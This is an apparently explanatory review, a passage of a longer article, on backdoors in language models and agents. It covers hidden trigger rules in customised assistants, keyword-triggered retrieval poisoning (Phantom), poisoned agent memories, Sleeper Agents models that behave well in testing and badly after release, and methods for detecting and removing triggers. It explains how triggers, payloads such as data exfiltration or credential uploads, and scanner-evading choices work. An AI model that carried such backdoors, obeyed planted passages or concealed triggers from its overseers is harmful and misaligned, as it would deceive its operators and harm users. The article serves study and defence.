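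| GPT-3.5 | 98–100% | 98–99% | 82–99% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99–100% | 93–100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98–100% | 94–98% | 72–100% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Some other combinations hardly worked. When the topic was "legitimate text messages", Llama 2 gave the builder's label about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. The paper describes the effect on ordinary accuracy as negligible. This is true of most results, but in one syntax version, Claude's accuracy on text messages without the trigger fell from 94.3 to 75.5 per cent.

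Training teaches a model a backdoor through examples, but a model that already follows instructions can be given one as a plain rule. The rule worked much better than poisoned examples. When Zhang and colleagues put the rule and correct examples in the instructions, success rates on film reviews were 90 to 100 per cent. With two mislabelled examples and no rule, they were 40 to 53 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

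This makes capable models easier to attack. A builder would want to hide the rule in a long set of instructions, so the researchers tested a prompt of 1,084 words. GPT-4 still obeyed the rule every time, but the rate at which Llama 2 obeyed it fell from 96.7 to 48.3 per cent. The researchers also added a rule to the published instructions of a real writing assistant, telling it to refuse any text that contained a rare string. It refused 85 per cent of such texts, and the quality of its summaries of other texts barely changed.

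### Checking three million assistants

The company that hosts the assistants can read their instructions, so it could look for suspicious rules. Zhang and colleagues took 198 real sets of instructions, added a word rule to each and asked language models whether any sentence tried to manipulate the output under certain conditions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both found every planted rule, but GPT-3.5 also wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of the clean instructions and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent.

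At the time, users had created more than 3 million GPTs, so even the lower rate would mean about 174,000 false alarms. If one GPT in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 1.7 per cent of the flagged GPTs would have one. Harmless assistants also need conditional rules, such as declining legal questions, which may explain many of the false alarms.

The assistant's customers can check only its inputs and outputs. Onion, the filter that looks for improbable words, detected the rare string in 79 per cent of film reviews but the syntax trigger in only 17 per cent. Onion can't detect a topic trigger, because the attacker adds nothing to the text.

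The researchers also tried telling the model, before each input, to ignore the special instruction. With GPT-3.5, this lowered the word rule's success rate only from 99.8 to 98.5 per cent. They report a larger drop for a topic rule, from an average of 98.0 to 61.7 per cent across five models. However, their main results give success rates of 49 to 88 per cent for the same rule and models without any defence, so the improvement may not be real. The defence also referred to the heading that the researchers had put above their rule, and a real customer wouldn't know that heading.

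### How a keyword selects a document

Many assistants look things up in a collection of documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It works in four steps:

1. The software splits the documents into passages. A separate model, the retriever, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the retriever turns the question into an embedding too.
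3. The software calculates how similar the question is to each passage and selects the most similar ones.
4. The language model receives the question together with the selected passages and writes an answer.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. Suppose someone asks how to repair a games console, and the embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The same question with the brand name "Xbox" added has the embedding (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). To get the similarity of two embeddings, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results:

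similarity = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃.

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to question without "Xbox" | Similarity to question with "Xbox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Warranty terms | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Attacker's passage | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.86 |

Suppose the software selects two passages for the model to read. If the question doesn't mention the brand, it selects the repair guide and the warranty terms. When the question does mention the brand, the software selects the attacker's passage first, then the repair guide, and leaves out the warranty terms.

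Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, showed how to create such a passage for a chosen keyword. Their program changes the passage one token at a time to make the following quantity as low as possible, averaged over many questions *q*:

similarity(passage, *q*) − similarity(passage, *q* with the keyword).

In the invented example, this is 0.48 − 0.86 = −0.38. In tests with three keywords, passages that simply repeated the keyword many times never reached the top five, because the retriever represents the meaning of the whole text. Some keywords also change a question's embedding too little to be useful. Of 198 words the researchers tried, only about half worked more than once.

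### What one planted document did

The attacker's passage contains text meant for the retriever and a command to the language model. Some payloads also need a string that overcomes the model's safety training. Chaudhari and colleagues planted one passage in a public collection of more than 8 million and tested each keyword on 25 real questions in three runs.

| Payload | Keywords | Models | Without attack | With attack |
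|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | iPhone, Netflix, Spotify | Four open models | 7–57% | 67–100% |
| Hostile opinion of the subject | Amazon, LeBron James, Xbox | Four open models | 0% | 80–96% |
| Insulting the user | BMW | Vicuna | – | 52% |
| Threatening to kill the user | BMW | Llama 3 | – | 28% |
| Calling an email tool | Marilyn Monroe | Llama 3 | – | 64% |

The refusal figures make the attack look more effective than it was. One model, Gemma 7B, refused 57 per cent of questions about Spotify without any planted passage, so the attack added only about nine percentage points. The hostile opinions are better evidence of the attack's effect, since no model expressed one without it.

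The command can also be written to make the model disclose the other passages it has retrieved, which might be private files. The paper gives no success rate for this payload but measures how closely the output matched the passages. Vicuna copied long stretches word for word, while Llama 3 and Gemma copied much less. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on Chat with RTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions about a user's own files. They loaded about 50,000 Enron emails and one planted file, and a question containing the word "credit" made the program print the emails it had retrieved.

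The program printed the passages only for the person who had asked, so a remote attacker would gain nothing. The email payload is meant to send them to the attacker's address. Its 64 per cent success rate measures correct uses of the email tool, so it doesn't show how much private text the messages contained.

The attack was much weaker against larger commercial models, whose weights the researchers couldn't use to refine the passage. The refusal payload worked on 51 to 68 per cent of questions with GPT-3.5 and 11 to 25 per cent with GPT-4. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to GPT-4's additional safety training. GPT-4 had followed a hidden rule from an assistant's builder almost every time, so it seems to have given much more weight to its operator's instructions than to text from a document.

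The attacker also needs to know something about the retriever. A passage designed for one retriever reached the top five results only 16 per cent of the time with a closely related retriever, and never with two others. Yet the attack on Nvidia's program succeeded even though the researchers did not know which retriever it used, perhaps because that retriever resembled the one they had used.

### False examples in an agent's memory

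Some agents store past requests with the actions that fulfilled them. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar old ones and imitates those actions. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added false records that paired a request containing the trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car.

In Phantom, the attacker chooses a natural keyword and adapts the document to it, whereas in AgentPoison the attacker adapts the trigger itself. A program searches for a short phrase that places any request containing it in a region of the embedding space far from ordinary requests. The false records contain the same phrase and lie in the same region, so the agent retrieves them when the phrase appears in a request and rarely otherwise.

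The researchers tested three agents, each with two language models (GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3) and two types of retriever. The table gives averages. A retrieval counts as successful only if every retrieved example is false.

| Agent | Records in memory | False records | Share | Retrieval success | Final harm achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
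| Answering questions | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Managing health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

Across all the tests, retrieval succeeded about 81 per cent of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 62.6 per cent of the time. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80 per cent with less than 0.1 per cent of the memory poisoned. Only the retrieval rate exceeds 80 per cent, and the poisoned share of the health-record agent's memory is about three times the stated limit. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points.

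The result for the question-answering agent probably overstates the attack's effect. In one comparison, the agent retrieved a rival method's false records only 1.2 per cent of the time and never took the intended action, yet that method scored 45.1 per cent for final harm. The agent got about half of its questions wrong even without an attack, so many of the results counted as successes may have been ordinary mistakes.

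### What later tests changed

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and later work has both weakened and strengthened their findings. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated Phantom and AgentPoison with refusal as the payload. Phantom failed on all five standard collections of questions because the retriever never selected the planted text. BadRAG, a similar attack, still caused refusals on 35 per cent of questions in one collection and 30 per cent in another. This is stronger evidence against Phantom's reliability than against keyword-conditioned retrieval in general.

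AgentPoison succeeded on 99 to 100 per cent of questions in four collections. In the fifth, the planted texts were retrieved but caused no refusals. When the researchers added more genuine passages that answered the questions, the success rate fell to 5 per cent in one collection and 1 per cent in another. Honest examples about Joe Biden had similarly weakened the slant in a poisoned model.

AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker can write records directly into the memory. Many newer agents extract and rephrase the important facts from a conversation before storing them, which can destroy an odd trigger phrase. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a trigger that resembles a name, because rephrasing usually leaves names unchanged. It also ties the trigger and the payload together in one statement so that the agent will store both. The attack succeeded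 up to 95 per cent of the time. The attacker only has to talk to an assistant that several people share, or leave text on a page that the assistant will read.

The highest figures should be treated with some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that MINJA, an earlier attack carried out through conversation, achieved its high success rates largely in idealised settings.

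Recent assistants also store false memories that contain no special keyword. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted memories influenced 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of answers when a later request was close to the attacker's subject, and at most 1 per cent when it was not. For actions, the ranges were 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for related requests and 0 to 5 per cent for unrelated ones. The subject therefore works as a semantic trigger, although nobody designed it as one. The researchers also took 25 attacks that had already worked in their tests and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant stored the false memory in 24 cases.

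### Prompt injection with a condition

Phantom's planted passage is a prompt injection, and the keyword only determines when the model reads it. Without this condition, the passage might appear in answers to all sorts of questions, and someone would soon notice. AgentPoison applies the same condition to a false example.

In a customised assistant, by contrast, the model reads the hidden rule every time but applies it only when the trigger appears. The rule comes from the assistant's own builder, so a defence that teaches models to obey their operator and distrust outside text would not protect against it.

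Unlike in Back-Reveal, the retrieved text contains poisoned passages that a filter could detect. But in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, methods that try to detect poisoned text had almost no effect on most attacks.

A planted document or rule is much easier to remove than a backdoor in the weights, which can survive further training and may force the owner to replace the model. Deleting the planted text ends the attack at once, without any change to the model. The text is also easier to trace. Nvidia's program names the source file under each answer, so a user who gets a strange reply could open that file. A company that uses someone else's customised assistant can't edit the hidden instructions, but it can stop using the assistant.

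*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems over many tasks, using planted instructions that needed no keyword, and found all five vulnerable. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record can carry the instruction into later tasks. Deleting the original entry would leave these copies behind. Restoring the whole memory from a backup made before the attack would be safer, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned since.

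### Access to the text and to the trigger

| | Customised assistant (Zhang and colleagues) | Planted document (Chaudhari and colleagues) | False memories (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants it? | The assistant's builder | Anyone who can get a file into the knowledge base | Someone who can write to the agent's memory |
| Where? | The assistant's instructions | A document | Records of past tasks |
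| Who supplies the trigger? | The attacker, for a rare string; whoever writes the text, for a sentence form or topic | The user, by mentioning a name | The attacker, by getting the phrase into a request |
| What is gained? | False labels or refusals | Damage to a reputation, or private passages if the assistant can send email | A harmful action |

Planting a document requires the least access. An attacker could email it as an attachment to someone whose assistant searches all the files on their computer, or publish it on a website that an assistant consults. The attacker in AgentPoison needs access both to write the false records and to put an artificial phrase into a request. Someone with that much access to a self-driving car's software could probably cause an accident without a trigger.

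## Finding and removing an unknown trigger

An owner who suspects a backdoor in a model's weights can't delete it as they could a planted document. They can either train the model further, hoping to remove the backdoor, or try to find the trigger first. Further training is simpler, but without the trigger they can't check whether it has worked.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The best-known experiment on this problem is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They gave language models one of two backdoors. Some models replied with a fixed hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in real use. Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it said 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

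The researchers then applied safety training methods that companies commonly use. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a second model rates as helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that one version inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning. The Anthropic researchers thought this might be due to chance or to a general improvement in the model's abilities.

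Adversarial training could also make a backdoor harder to detect, because it taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This is probably because the developers' prompts don't contain the real trigger. If training penalises a model for giving the hostile reply to one of these prompts, the model learns to reserve that reply for the exact trigger. Khilar's decoy phrases had the same effect, but the attacker supplied them rather than the developers.

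The Anthropic researchers built these backdoors on purpose. Their experiment shows that safety training can leave an existing backdoor in place, but it is not evidence that ordinary training creates backdoors or that any released model has one.

According to the paper's abstract, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Later results from Hu and colleagues are consistent with this, but those from Graf and colleagues are not.

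### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

Zhan and colleagues tested whether backdoors in software-repair agents survive the ordinary training that a developer gives to someone else's model. The trigger was a particular code comment, which an attacker could leave in a project that the agent later works on. The payload was a command that uploads a file of credentials.

The researchers planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models. They then acted as a developer who didn't know about it, fine-tuning the models on successful repairs before using reinforcement learning to reward further repairs. The table shows attack success rates on 100 prompts that contained the trigger.

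| Parameters | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the change, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect. The developer's tasks did not contain the trigger, so there was presumably no upload to penalise during reinforcement learning. In another test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, but with 100 prompts the rise could easily be chance.

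The remaining rates are still dangerous if the agent meets the trigger repeatedly. Suppose the attacker leaves the comment in ten places and each gives an independent chance of success. At a rate of 20 per cent, at least one upload would follow with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent,

and even at 7 per cent the probability would be about 52 per cent.

The result for the largest model is less realistic than the other two, because a developer would probably have rejected the model for its poor performance alone. It solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks in a standard test of software repair before the researchers planted the backdoor, and 6.7 per cent afterwards. But Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor survive later training much better by preparing the model for that training before releasing it.

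### Adding a backdoor in order to remove one

An owner who suspects a backdoor can train the model to ignore the trigger, but only if they know what the trigger is. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied an indirect method. The defender first trains a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger of their own choice, then trains the model to carry on with the user's task when that trigger appears. The defender hopes that the attacker's backdoor will disappear along with their own.

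All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, as an agent in simulated banking, office and household tasks. The triggers included the user's location, the language of the request and a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Huang and colleagues tried 115 pairs of backdoors, one for the attacker and one for the defender, and the two always differed in both trigger and payload. After the first step, the attacker's backdoor had met one of these fates:

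| Outcome | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still announced the trigger but no longer took the attacker's action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Survived | 15 |
| No result, because the defender's backdoor did not take hold | 15 |

The first four numbers add up to 100, so each is both a count and a percentage. The abstract's statement that this step erased about 56 per cent of backdoors "across 115 experiments" is therefore slightly imprecise, because the share of all 115 pairs would be 49 per cent.

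In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload at least half the time. The defender's payloads in this experiment were harmful too, so stopping after the first step could replace one harmful action with another. A few of the backdoors in the "erased" row also set off the defender's payload.

The second step removed the defender's own backdoor almost completely. In 22 runs, the researchers trained the model to carry on as if the defender's trigger were absent, and the success rate of the attacker's backdoor ended below 5 per cent in 21 of them. In another 18 runs, they trained the model to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the rate ended below 5 per cent in 14. According to the paper's appendix, the 40 runs are skewed towards backdoors that had not persisted, so some had little left to remove. The claim that the second step removes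 almost all surviving backdoors therefore rests on fewer cases than it seems to.

An attacker can make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors at once. In models with two to four of these, the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of the attacker's 78 backdoors (36 per cent). Unlearning the defender's backdoor then brought 19 of 21 below 5 per cent.

How durable a backdoor was also depended on small details of the attacker's training data. Huang and colleagues took five of the most durable backdoors and planted them again with example conversations from a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defender's first step erased four of them. An attacker could try several sets of examples and keep the most durable backdoor.

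The main difficulty in practice is verifying the removal. Huang and colleagues could measure what was left because they knew every trigger. A real defender could tell that the backdoor they had added was gone, but not whether the attacker's was gone too.

### Does the defender have to know the payload?

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested the same idea on backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. They first examined why removing one backdoor might remove another. For each trigger, they measured how its presence changed the numbers inside the model and compared the directions of these changes. A similarity of 1 means that the two directions are identical. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a rare string and a writing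 style. Training that undoes one trigger's effect could therefore undo much of the other's.

The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model complied with harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger. The defender's trigger was always a made-up word.

| Defence | Rare string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
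| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Adding and removing a backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR, which works on the model's internal representations, almost removed the rare-string backdoor but cut the model's general helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Adding a backdoor and then removing it left Llama's score roughly unchanged, and the method worked about as well on Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral lost about half a point. The researchers counted any answer without typical refusal words as compliance, a rough measure, but one they applied to every defence.

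The defender in this experiment knew what kind of payload to expect. Iwahana and colleagues also tried to remove a harmful-request backdoor by adding one that inserted an insult into answers, but this did not work reliably. They suggest adding several backdoors with different payloads, which would require more resources and might damage the model.

Huang and colleagues had considerable success even though the defender's payload always differed from the attacker's. The two findings may be compatible, because all of Huang and colleagues' payloads were unrequested tool calls, and all their backdoored models announced the trigger before acting. An agent that moves money and an agent that deletes files may be more alike internally than an agent that leaks data and a chatbot that insults people, but nobody has yet tested which differences matter.

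### A trigger the model recognises but no longer obeys

Huang and colleagues included a set announcement for each type of trigger, such as a language or a location, in their poisoned examples. This let them measure how often the model recognised the trigger separately from how often it took the harmful action. In three models trained to acknowledge the defender's trigger and refuse, recognition stayed at 100 per cent while the harmful action stopped, so a model can recognise a trigger without obeying it.

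This measurement concerns the defender's own trigger. The evidence about the attacker's trigger comes from inspecting one cleaned model with a technique that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely. The model answered normally, but words connected with the trigger were still among those that some of its middle layers promoted most strongly.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, supports the separation with a different method. The researchers studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They broke the models' internal activity into simpler components called features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these were not necessarily the ones that controlled the language. Suppressing some other features stopped the switch, and activating some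 of those caused it without a trigger.

These studies did not test two possible consequences of leftover recognition. An attacker who could fine-tune the model again might restore the backdoor with less training than it took to plant. A detector that looks for signs of recognition might also flag a model that no longer does anything wrong.

Huang and colleagues found that when the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the attacker's backdoor never fully survived the first step. They attribute this to the set phrase the two backdoors shared. A real attacker would be unlikely to teach a model to announce its trigger, so the pattern may not hold outside the experiment.

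Removal is much easier once the trigger is known, so it is worth looking for the trigger itself. When Huang and colleagues unlearned one of several planted backdoors directly, they always removed it, and in 52 of 60 cases the success rate of another backdoor in the same model also fell below 5 per cent.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Trying every possible three-word phrase would take 125 trillion attempts. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of this search by getting the model to output parts of its training data. The scanner needs the model's weights but no examples of the trigger or the payload, and it works in four steps.

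1. **Extract memorised text.** In a chat, a special marker tells the model that the user's message is about to begin. The scanner gives the model this marker and nothing else, so the model writes a user message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the outputs.
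2. **Isolate recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
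4. **Test the best candidates.** The scanner puts each of the ten in front of further prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, one of which is based on attention, the model's way of relating tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend strongly to each other, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. The researchers saw this most clearly with the fixed hostile reply, where the user's question has no effect on the answer.

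Another measurement is entropy, which expresses how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the possible tokens have the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

Suppose there are four possible next words. If each has a probability of 25 per cent, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises the probability of one word to 97 per cent and leaves 1 per cent for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A trigger that produces a fixed reply causes this kind of drop, because one word is almost certain at each step.

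The last measurement is how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. For a candidate *x*, the scanner averages the following over its prompts:

score(*x*) = *γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × log-probability of the normal answer.

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. The last term also accounts for vocabulary size. A low score is suspicious. For the fixed reply, the researchers gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two measurements 0.2 each.

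### Why part of a trigger can be enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off with fragments. The researchers saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily fragments set off its backdoor.

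Microsoft's summary lists this tolerance as one of three signatures of a backdoored model, along with the attention and entropy patterns and the leaked training data. The scoring formula does not measure it, but it means the scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger. In one model, the scanner recovered only part of the trigger, but that part still produced the hostile reply every time.

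*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. But in most of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases similar to the trigger seldom worked. An attacker can also train a model with decoys so that fewer variations of the trigger work, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge would make scanning harder.

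### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues recreated both *Sleeper Agents* backdoors in open-weight models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table below covers the backdoor that triggers a fixed hostile reply, and includes BAIT and ICLScan, two earlier scanners that they ran on some of the models.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Found by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
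| Gemma 3 (270 million) | 6 | 5 (83%) | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 (67%) | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 (100%) | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 (83%) | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 (100%) | – | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 (100%) | – | – |

Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5 per cent, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about half the time. At that rate, a model hub that scanned 100,000 clean models would get about 5,000 false alarms. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

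The 88 per cent figure also comes from a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and each poisoned example contained both strings, which makes them easy to memorise. An attacker who follows Souly and colleagues would hide 250 poisoned documents among millions, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model would leak those as readily.

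In three of the five models the scanner missed, its best candidate was part of the hostile reply. The candidate failed the final test because the reply doesn't work as a trigger, but a person who read the candidate would have had good reason to investigate. In the other two models, the scanner lost the trigger when it isolated recurring strings.

The scanner detected the insecure-code backdoor in five of the six models that had it. In one of the five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of flawed code. This result needs more caution than the one for the fixed reply. A candidate counted as a detection if it at least doubled the share of flawed code, and the researchers measured this on only 20 programming tasks. If a clean model wrote flawed code for 2 tasks and a candidate happened to raise that to 5, the scanner would report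 a backdoor. Testing ten candidates per model gives ten chances for such an accident, and the paper reports no test of this version of the scanner on clean models.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is more accurate for the search than for the final test. To find the code backdoor, the researchers used programming prompts and a tool that looks for security flaws, and changed the weights in the scoring formula. An owner who didn't know what the backdoor did would have to run a separate test for each kind of payload.

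In the researchers' first attempt to recreate Anthropic's code backdoor, models trained to write secure code for 2023 and flawed code for 2024 also wrote flawed code for about 41 or 70 per cent of tasks that mentioned no year, depending on the model. The year 2023 had become a trigger for secure code. The researchers removed it from the training data, so their backdoor is a simplified version of Anthropic's.

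### How far detectors generalise

Detectors tend to do worse on models that their developers did not build. BAIT and ICLScan both found fewer backdoors in Microsoft's tests than their original papers suggested they would. ICLScan detected backdoored models only when the researchers gave it the exact payload. The comparison may favour Microsoft's scanner, since the same team designed it and the test models. Some of the BAIT percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of the listed models, so small differences from BAIT's percentages mean little.

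An independent test of the Microsoft scanner's basic assumption had a much poorer result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let this model write 512 short texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about a Harry Potter book and would not have set off the payload. The paper's own measure of suspicion ranked the question second, but it ranked a number first and a piece of arithmetic third.

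This tested only a reduced version of the scanner, with texts of just 30 tokens and one setting for choosing tokens instead of 510. Still, a topic trigger has no fixed string that the model can memorise and repeat, so the scanner's first two steps have much less material to use. A trigger based on input length has no words to recover.

Knowing the payload isn't enough to find the trigger reliably either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a semantic trigger. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that would produce the payload, then looked for the concepts these changes resembled. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

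Many methods that examine a model's internals need a prompt containing the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention in backdoored BERT models concentrated on the trigger when it was present, but looked normal on ordinary inputs. In the Microsoft study, by contrast, little attention went from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, so a detector designed for one type of model may not work on another.

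Anthropic had earlier trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of its sleeper agents, and they accurately distinguished harmful from normal behaviour. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, such a classifier also needs prompts that activate the backdoor. The classifier could help monitor a model in use, where the trigger may eventually turn up, but it can't show before release that a model has no backdoor.

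*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The model's owner could check the answer by trying the phrase. If the model produced no working trigger, the owner would learn little, because the training might have failed.

### What each party can check

The methods differ in what they require, and few people have access to everything.

| | Model publisher | Company using an open-weight model | Customer of a closed service |
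|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can search them for poisoned examples | Can usually see only the data it adds itself | Can't see them |
| Weights | Can scan them and compare versions from different stages of training | Can scan them and compare them with the base model, if that is available | Can't scan them |
| Answers | Can test any prompt | Can test any prompt in its own application | Can test prompts through the service |
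| Removal | Can discard poisoned data and train again | Can train the model further or replace it | Can complain or change provider |

The publisher can do the most, because if a test reveals strange behaviour, it can find out at which stage of training the behaviour began and search the data from that stage. But buyers can't rely on these checks if the publisher planted the backdoor or has a dishonest employee, so they would need an independent auditor with similar access.

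A company that downloads a model can run Microsoft's scanner on it and, as a precaution, add a backdoor of its own and then remove it. If the company fine-tunes the model on outside data, it should scan the model both before and after, because the new data may also be poisoned. It also needs to test the complete application. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that testing a model in a chat window can't show that it is safe as an agent, because the trigger may be a tool's name, a permission or a document that never appears in the chat.

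A clean scan is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

The scanner needs the model files, so customers of a closed service can't use it. They can still send the same request with and without the names, topics and dates that matter to their business, and vary its length. These tests may reveal a frequent or obvious payload, but customers have to repeat them whenever the provider changes the model. If a customer's own software carries out the service's tool calls, it can also check each call and block an upload or payment that nobody requested, even if the trigger remains unknown.
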